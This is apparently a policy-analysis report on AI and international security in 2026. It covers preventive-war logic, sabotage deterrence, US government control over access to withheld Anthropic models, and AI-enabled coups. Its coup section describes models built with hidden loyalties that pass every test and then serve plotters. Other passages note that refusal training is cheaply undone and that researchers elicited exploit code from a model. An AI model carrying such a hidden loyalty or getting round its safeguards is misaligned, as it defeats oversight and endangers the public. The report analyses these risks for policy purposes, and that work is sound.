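A foreign government has similar reasons to doubt an American AI company's promise. The company may not keep control of its model, since the US government can buy access to it or issue orders, as it did in June 2026. Rivals may also see little difference between the company and the US government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

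Company leaders have sometimes encouraged this view. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who remembers that essay may not believe that Project Glasswing is purely defensive.

The worst fear is that the holder will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. Claude Mythos Preview gives nobody anything close to this. A rival would worry about later systems and how much warning it would get. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, but they point out that a government might go to war because it feared one.

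### The commitment problem

Political scientists call Gorbachev's difficulty a commitment problem. The side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later have the power and motive to break. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives this as one reason rational states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which Patell and Guest cite as the canonical example of a shift in power causing war even when neither side is hiding anything.

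An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A state and its rising rival divide something worth 1 in every period. Each values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A war costs each side 1, and the winner takes everything from then on. If each side has an even chance of winning now, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each.

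Both could do better than that if the rival gave the state 0.45 in every period, for a total of 4.5 for the state and 5.5 for the rival. But suppose a new technology will cut the state's chance of winning to 0.2 from the next period onwards. War will then be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to the state, so the rival can reduce the state's share to 0.1 a period without provoking a fight. The state can foresee this. Even if the rival concedes everything today, the state gets 1 now and 0.9 × 1 later, or 1.9 in total. War now is worth 4, so the state attacks.

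If the state's later chance of winning is *p*, accepting everything today is worth

1 + 0.9 × (10*p* − 1),

which falls below 4 once *p* is less than about 0.43. A modest decline from 0.5 is therefore enough to cause a war that both sides would have liked to avoid.

Real governments would rarely be certain that a decline was coming. Suppose the state thinks its chance will fall to 0.2 with probability *q* and otherwise stay at 0.5. Accepting everything today is then worth 1 + 0.9 × [4(1 − *q*) + *q*], or 4.6 − 2.7*q*. This is at least 4, and peace holds, as long as *q* is below about 22%. The larger the possible decline, the less likely it has to be to cause a war:

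| State's chance of winning after the shift | Probability of the shift above which it attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 22% |
| 0.1 or less | 17% |

The last row covers a decisive strategic advantage. A state with so little chance of winning would no longer gain anything by fighting, so the rival could take everything.

Secrecy affects *q*. A state that cannot see what its rival has in reserve may put the chance of a large shift above the limit when the true chance is far below it, and attack to prevent an advantage its rival was not about to gain. Disclosure would prevent that war. If the shift is coming, however, disclosure only confirms the state's fear, and to avoid war the rival would have to change what it will be able or willing to do later.

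The state tolerates a higher risk of decline when war is more costly. At a cost of 3 instead of 1, it accepts up to a 44% chance of falling to 0.2 without attacking. At a cost of 4 or more, it never attacks, because war is then worth no more than the 1 it can have today.

The example also treats war as the only way to stop the shift, although a state could take more limited preventive action. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The methods include missile strikes, sabotage, cyberattack and assassination, and states have used or considered nearly all of them against countries developing nuclear weapons.

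### Why a race for dominance may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use this logic to argue against a US race to superintelligence. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their survival. But if both are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished.

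Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war, and they think all of them fail. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely to work. Or rivals might stay calm because they expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that nobody had time for safety.

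They also expect espionage to cause trouble whether or not it succeeds. If spies can steal the research, the work the leader funded also helps its rival, and the leader's advantage shrinks. If they cannot, the rival has more reason to use force. Very tight security would probably concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

A leading state with nuclear weapons could retaliate, but Katzke and Futerman think a desperate rival might still risk a limited attack with conventional or cyber weapons. The rival would weigh the risk of escalation against what it saw as the certain and permanent loss of its security.

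Winning would also be dangerous. To give the leader a decisive advantage, the system would have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene. The leader's own safety researchers would then have very little time to learn how to control it. Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it great power within their own country.

Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman treat the choice as a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe that even quite imperfect verification would be enough.

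The figure is low because holding back alone is scored at 0, almost as high as a mutual race at 1. Yet the argument assumes that a state without superintelligence would be at the mercy of a rival that had it. If that outcome is scored at −90 instead, a state needs to be 92% confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is disastrous too. If it also scores −90, a state should hold back however little it trusts its rival. Their case therefore depends on convincing governments that a race would be about as bad as being at a rival's mercy.

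Their argument is only against racing to superintelligence, and they say a state could pursue a general technological lead without such a race. They also think outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. That seems less likely for skills that emerge from general training, like those of Claude Mythos Preview. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike, and AI is so deeply integrated into both sectors, that inspectors could not verify limits without seeing economic or military secrets.

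### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence as a different way to keep any state from dominating. Their system, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, by physically damaging data centres. Every state expects this response, so none makes such a bid.

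If the threat works, it deals with the commitment problem directly. A state that can reliably stop its rival's project does not have to trust any promise about how the rival would use the result. Sabotage should also harm the state that carries it out much less than war would, so the state would be more willing to carry out the threat.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. He also objects that intelligence about the other side's progress would be unreliable, that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that the policy could itself be destabilising. A short forum post, *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, similarly argues that people may recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, so a state that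 fears being too late has a reason to strike early.

Withholding makes the threshold problem worse. A state that relied on sabotage would have to decide whether unreleased models, like those METR learned of inside Anthropic, were part of a bid for dominance, probably without knowing how many there were or what they could do. If it wrongly decided that they were, it would be attacking a company that was only developing a product.

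Protective use of a withheld model could also weaken this kind of deterrence. If Project Glasswing partners that run large data centres, such as Microsoft, use Claude Mythos Preview to repair their systems, foreign saboteurs will find it harder to get in. For the companies this is ordinary security, but it would weaken the threat of a government that relied on being able to disable American AI projects. Mueller makes the general point that a state cannot maximise both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals.

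States would also need to deter sabotage below the agreed threshold, and Mueller explains why retaliation may not do this. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment. Retaliating in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, since it might accept damage to its own AI projects if the leader's more valuable ones were damaged too.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND in June, suggests that the outcome could be actual sabotage instead of restraint. It models competition between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which both countries choose sabotage even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

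Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that might follow an AI breakthrough, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. He finds that each worsens competition and instability. The result for repeated play is surprising because states that expect to meet again can usually punish each other for cheating, which Jervis thought made cooperation easier.

Repetition could fail to sustain restraint if a state expects that cheating will leave its victim unable to punish it. A simple calculation, separate from Root's model, illustrates this. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report, a state gets 3 a round for mutual restraint, 4 for pressing ahead alone and 2 if both press ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30. A state that cheats once and then faces permanent retaliation gets 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, so it does not cheat. But if cheating once has more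 than about a 44% chance of winning the contest outright, and so bringing 4 in every later round, cheating has a higher expected payoff than restraint.

In Root's final version, the countries also face dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse of AI, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems to others. These shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation, at least on limiting that spread. This result is less hopeful than Katzke and Futerman's because cooperation appears only once governments give the shared dangers enough weight. But in both, the value of restraint depends on how seriously governments take those dangers.

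### Why dominance and preventive war may be unlikely

Fearon, whose 1995 article helped establish the commitment problem, doubts that AI will shift power enough to justify a preventive war. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, he argues that nuclear weapons have broken the link between general strength and the ability to conquer. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country made much richer by AI would face the same danger if it invaded a nuclear-armed state.

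To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or build an almost perfect defence against them. An attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores, and destroy them at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. For example, if an attack had 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, it would succeed only about 37% of the time. The defender could lower the odds further by using decoys or by choosing positions and routes at random.

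Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to build. If AI made it possible to build a shield like the one Reagan imagined, other countries would look for ways around it, such as smuggling small nuclear devices into the defended country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, partly, it seems, because of concern about American missile defence.

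In terms of the worked example, nuclear weapons keep a state's bargaining power from collapsing when its rival gets stronger. They also raise the cost of war, possibly so much that the state would never attack. Fearon concludes that fear that a rival will develop powerful AI first does not justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive strike. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups to make biological or chemical weapons. That is a reason to keep some capabilities from the public, even if no state can use them to dominate others.

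Fearon's argument is less reassuring about cyber capabilities. If both sides can break into each other's military networks, neither can fully trust its own systems, and he thinks this might make both a little more reluctant to start a war. But one side might be able to find every flaw in its own networks while disabling the other's command systems. He thinks this advantage could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a short time, though he does not know whether such an advantage is realistic. A government that withheld a model skilled at finding flaws, and used it for both purposes, would be moving towards that advantage. A rival might then fear losing a conventional war over a disputed territory such as Taiwan, even if it was confident of its own survival.

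Mueller also expects deterrence to prevent most large wars, because the harm they would cause is obvious and leaders tend to avoid large risks that they recognise. China may not want to stop American progress. Its leaders might prefer to learn from it, steal what they can and then deploy the technology faster than the Americans do. They might also doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private company.

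Both authors allow that leaders might misjudge the situation. Mueller stresses that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can actually do. He cites Japan, which started a disastrous war out of desperation in 1941, and says that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly desperate. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military importance of advanced AI, though he concedes that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

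Researchers disagree about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and RAND researchers, including Mueller, at the low end. The sceptics make a strong case that a full-scale attack on a nuclear power would be irrational, but their argument does not rule out a cyberattack on a data centre or the sabotage of a training run. Mueller himself considers small or hidden attacks harder to deter than major wars, and warns that they can escalate.

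Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest preparing for these dangers without trying to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new military uses of AI. Backup facilities and quick repairs make sabotage less rewarding, and they give a rival little to fear unless it relies on sabotage for its own security.

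### How a leading state could demonstrate restraint

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They call this strategy restraint. It is meant to protect the United States from preventive war, so it requires no sympathy for the adversaries.

They identify two main obstacles. First, a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may become trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. Second, its intentions may change, because new leaders take office or because the prospect of dominance tempts the current ones. Gorbachev faced both obstacles in 1986, when he had to judge how the United States would act under a future president once it no longer feared Soviet missiles.

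A state can try to make its promise believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds:

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at risk |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money spent on mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a foreign base |
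| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the money if it keeps the promise | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk and instalment costs fail as signals in their model because an aggressive state has even more reason to pay them than a restrained one. Suppose that dominance is worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would cost either of them 10. An aggressive state would spend 20 on looking peaceful, because it would still gain 30 after breaking its word. The signal would have to cost more than 60 before an aggressive state preferred war to pretending, and a restrained state would not pay that much to avoid a war that costs 10.

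A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is at least 50, an aggressive state gains nothing by seeking dominance, and a restrained state never incurs it. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state could ignore them.

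Patell and Guest therefore consider putting valuable assets out of the state's reach. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival's sovereignty, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This threat would deter the United States only if it valued the chips more than dominance, and a state with overwhelming power might take them back. But the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

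The alternative is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of domination. The United States might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities or that refuse to use them, whoever gives the order. It might also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. If these guarantees were complete and verifiable, a rival would not need to trust American intentions.

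Nobody currently knows how to provide such a guarantee. Users can still get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A system that could not attack anyone might still help invent a weapon or build a successor without the same limits. A rival would also need to verify that no undisclosed systems existed. Withholding a model makes verification harder, because the secrecy that keeps rivals from copying it also keeps them from confirming that it is safe for them.

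Even a convincing signal of restraint may not prevent an attack, because intentions can change. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that believes a country's current leaders are restrained will still attack if the probability of the country turning aggressive later is greater than the losses from preventive war divided by the losses from being dominated. If the rival would lose 10 units from war and 100 from domination, the limit is 10%. A country that elects a president every four years may struggle to keep its rivals' estimate of that probability below 10%.

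For the near future, they suggest combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike and could tighten the rules that allow some covert operations to go unreported for long periods. Regular diplomacy would show whether American intentions seemed to be changing. Some measures could backfire, because new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might signal that such weapons were close.

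These measures would be most useful where a rival already doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival assigns a probability of 50% to each of the first two and 80% to the third. The combined probability is 20%, which is above the 17% limit in the worked example for a loss of all bargaining power. If reassurance lowers the third probability to 50%, the combined probability falls to 12.5% and peace holds. But if the rival then discovers a hidden programme and raises its estimate of the chance that the United States will gain the advantage to 80%, the combined probability returns to 20%.

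## Who controls a capability that is kept private

A promise about how a withheld capability will be used is reliable only as far as the promiser controls that capability, and in 2026 control changed hands within weeks. In April, Anthropic alone chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the US Commerce Secretary had a list of organisations that could use the newer Mythos 5, and he could change it at any time. Congress had passed no law on the matter.

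### How the US government became a gatekeeper

A company that restricts a model has to decide who can use it. Anthropic chose its first Project Glasswing partners without needing anyone's approval, and OpenAI did the same with the members of Daybreak, its own programme for defenders.

The government's first step was an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under it, the director of the NSA decides, with the help of classified tests, which models are powerful enough at cyber tasks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with the government to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and a clause says that this section of the order does not authorise any mandatory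 licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes the order as building "significant institutional architecture" for reviewing models before release.

Ten days later, the government used a compulsory power instead. Anthropic had just released two versions of one model, Fable 5 for the general public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either version without a licence. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for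 everyone, including American defenders.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

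That is hard to reconcile with what the department told Congress. Under Secretary Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, testified in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the same testing centre. The administration's other complaint was that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

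On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed blocked. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions were approved, citing one unnamed source.

OpenAI announced the same day that only customers approved by the administration would get its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This time the government had only asked for the restriction. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI's main competitor had just lost two products overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

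The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to some US organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating access for its other American and foreign partners. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them and significant computing power. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although an order the president had signed four weeks earlier disclaimed any power to require approval.

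### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the export-control bureau tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. He cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign person. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern and called the worldwide scope "without precedent". Members of the House of Representatives also questioned this new use of export controls in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

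*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, raises the more basic question of whether using Fable 5 counts as an export at all. Users send questions over the internet and get answers back, but never receive the model's weights or code. The bureau had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a foreign developer might use enough of the answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The essay finds this reply weak because the rules on releases to foreigners within the United States already exempt compiled software, which a patient expert can also reverse-engineer.

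A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, after negotiating with Anthropic, so the legal question stayed open. The speed of events matters more here than who had the better legal argument. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and complied the same day, although it thought the order was a misunderstanding. A government can decide who uses a model for weeks on a doubtful legal theory, as long as the company prefers negotiating to breaking the order.

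### Who chose the users from July to December

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models. Its story, available as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two people familiar with the matter. One said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases. A White House official denied this and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

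Later reports support the anonymous sources more than the denial. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies trying to become "trusted partners" without knowing how the administration chose those partners. In August, the administration classified its review framework, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026), a second-hand account of Axios's reporting. Open-source models are exempt from the review, and participation is officially still voluntary.

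Limits on access also affected close allies. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it. But AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

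Meanwhile, the administration's public policy was becoming lighter. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises the one-page accord, which contains voluntary commitments to safety controls, audits and outside evaluation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and aimed to have independent board committees meet by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover how companies monitor their models but do not specify who may use them.

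On 1 December, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available on a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), public-sector security teams must pass Anthropic's own verification programme and meet further conditions. The company therefore still vets users, including those who work for the state. But officials can probably block a customer or a country from getting access by asking Anthropic, and no published rule covers what happens if the company refuses.

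State control of access has one advantage for other governments, which is that a state can offer access in a treaty and keep its side of the bargain, while a company cannot bind the United States. The disadvantage is that a foreign hospital or bank that Anthropic turns away can no longer assume the decision was commercial, because the U.S. government may have been behind it.

### Why dependence gives a gatekeeper power

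A supplier that controls access to a model gains more when users have worse alternatives. Suppose access is worth 100 to a user whose best alternative is worth 60. A deal then creates a gain of 40. If the two sides bargain equally well, they split this gain evenly, so the supplier takes 20 and the user keeps 80. If the alternative falls to 20, the gain from a deal rises to 80 and the supplier takes 40, twice as much as before, even though the model has not improved.

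If *A* is the value of the best alternative, the supplier takes (100 − *A*)/2:

| Value of the best alternative | Supplier takes | User keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 95 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |

This assumes that the supplier loses nothing if the user walks away, which is roughly true of a large developer and one small customer. The supplier can also ask for things other than money. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, to help it find and stop misuse. Anthropic admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this put it at a real disadvantage with customers. Users accept such terms more readily when no alternative is as good.

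Exclusivity matters because a user's best alternative to one supplier is a second supplier. If two companies sell equally good models, a user bargaining with one can go to the other. Under the same rule, each company can charge only half of what the other charges, which is possible only if both prices are zero. Real companies have costs and don't push each other's prices that low, but the example shows that much of a gatekeeper's power comes from being the only supplier.

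A user's alternative can get worse, for example if a government bans it. An essay in Foreign Policy in Focus, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), argues that the June order gave OpenAI an advantage because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. For nearly three weeks, customers who would have bargained by using competing offers from OpenAI and its competitor could not do so.

Users can also weaken their own bargaining position. The consulting firm Booz Allen said that one analyst with Claude Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. If Booz Allen disbanded the larger team, rebuilding it would be expensive, and the firm would have less leverage at the next negotiation because it could not easily work without the model. Going without the model may also become riskier as others get access. A bank without it becomes an easier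 target than its competitors once they have used it to repair their software.

Published models reduce the bargaining power of suppliers that keep theirs private. CNBC reported in July that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in general performance. For ordinary work, such an alternative might be worth 90, and the supplier could take only 5. But Kimi K3 was still far behind at offensive cyber tasks, so security teams had a weaker alternative than most users and probably less bargaining power.

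The example also applies to bargaining between a company and the government. If the company earns 20 from a sale when the government permits it and nothing when the government forbids it, an even split gives the government 10. The government can take its share as early access, free computing power or a say in who else gets the model. Anthropic promised early access and computing power while Fable 5 was off the market. It described its promises as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much of what it promised was due to the order.

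In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had other suppliers. By 1 May, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems. Competition protects customers from a company that controls access to a capability, but it also weakens a company that refuses a customer for good reasons.

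### Power that no longer needs many people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. In the past, anyone attempting this needed soldiers to obey, officials to keep the government running and specialists to plan and carry out the operation. Each of them could refuse, and many could warn others.

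Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI might remove this protection. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty, which pass every test and then serve the plotters once an army has deployed them. Or a few people in a company or government could gain exclusive use of superhuman abilities in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack. Withholding a capability affects exclusive use most directly, because it determines how many people have that capability.

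Suppose a coup needs 100 people, all of them essential, and each has an independent 95% chance of going along. The chance that all 100 do is about 0.6%. If AI can do the work of 95 of them, the coup needs only five people, and the chance rises to 77%. This example overstates the protection that came from needing many people, because people in a real coup do not decide independently. Soldiers often wait to see which side is winning, and one regiment's obedience can lead others to obey.

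The argument assumes that AI can replace experts in most of the jobs a seizure of power requires, that it will obey the plotters when they break the law, and that nobody else has systems good enough to stop them. None of these conditions held in 2026. Claude Mythos Preview could break into a poorly defended network but could not physically occupy a government building, and GPT-5.5 was nearly as capable. A developer might also train a model to refuse illegal orders, although that training is not permanent.

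Exclusive use makes the last of these assumptions more realistic. Here the argument conflicts with the race models, in which a long lead lets the leader be careful. Davidson and his co-authors consider a long lead dangerous because nobody else is strong enough to resist the people who control the capability. Both views can be right, so a state choosing how far ahead it wants its own developers to be may have to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

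Controlling who uses a model is also different from being able to use it. Lutnick's order gave the government only a veto, whereas early access lets officials use a model that the public does not have. The Blaze, citing Axios' sources, adds that company employees have only limited use of a new model during its 30-day review. If that is accurate, a group of officials has nearly exclusive use of the model during the review, under a procedure that nobody outside can read. This is no reason for alarm now, because several agencies take part and the models are not powerful enough to overthrow a government, but the arrangement would be a bad one to keep for much stronger systems.

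Independent institutions can still interfere with government control of a private capability. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that a California court struck down one of the measures against Anthropic in August as unlawful retaliation, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk in September. In October, Anthropic nonetheless signed a new agreement to sell Claude to government bodies at a discount. A company that sells to the state while suing it is not simply an arm of the state. A foreign rival would still be unwise to rely on this independence, since the courts took months to act and left part of the government's action in place.

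Davidson and his co-authors want rules that stop AI from assisting a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, frontier systems shared among several independent parties, and governments that buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. They do not conclude that developers should publish everything. Under their proposals, a capability could stay off the open market without any single group having sole access to it.

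### The case for having few holders

Supporters of withholding can cite the June order. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user worldwide within hours. Nobody could do that with an open-weight model, because thousands of people would have copies. A government that wants to be able to stop a dangerous system therefore has a reason to prefer that few developers hold it, on servers they control.

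A capability is also easier to inspect when few developers hold it. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations study its unreleased models, with access to internal resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems when an evaluation needs them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* identifies the four as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Too few people have the skills to do this work at hundreds of developers. The arrangement's weaknesses are that OpenAI signed up the evaluators itself and that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

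Agreement should also be easier to reach among fewer holders. If a limit on a capability works only when every holder accepts it, and each accepts independently with a probability of 90%, the limit works 81% of the time with two holders, 53% with six and 12% with twenty. The plot of a hundred people failed for the same reason, so requiring many participants protects against conspiracies but also makes treaties harder to reach.

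The strongest argument for withholding a model is that a gatekeeper can open access later but cannot take back a release. Suppose general release has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 40 and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100. Releasing the model now is then worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 on average. If the gatekeeper would learn which case is true during a period of restricted access, waiting and then releasing the model only if it is safe is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32 on average, minus the loss from the delay.

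This calculation assumes that the gatekeeper will give up control once the model proves safe. If the probability of that is *r*, waiting is worth 32*r* before subtracting any loss from delay, which is better than immediate release only when *r* is above 37.5%. If the loss from delay is 5, the threshold rises to about 53%. *r* may be lower than that for a gatekeeper who profits from users' dependence, or for a government that likes keeping a list of who has access.

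Easier inspection also achieves little if the inspectors are weak or answer to the people they should be checking. The Commerce Department's testing centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear politics will shape its findings. A foreign government would have even less reason to rely on those findings if they stayed secret.

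### Whether safety restrictions protect incumbents' profits

Critics often accuse developers who warn about their own models of wanting rules that keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture (bending rules to serve the companies they govern). After the June order, he blamed the company for the government's scrutiny, saying its chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos".

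The economics behind the charge are sound. A safety rule that costs every developer $50 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. A rule against open-weight models would be even more valuable to companies that sell closed ones, since removing a free alternative doubled the supplier's share in the bargaining example. Even the warning can be good advertising, because it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the heads of both companies repeated their calls for stricter rules on 30 November.

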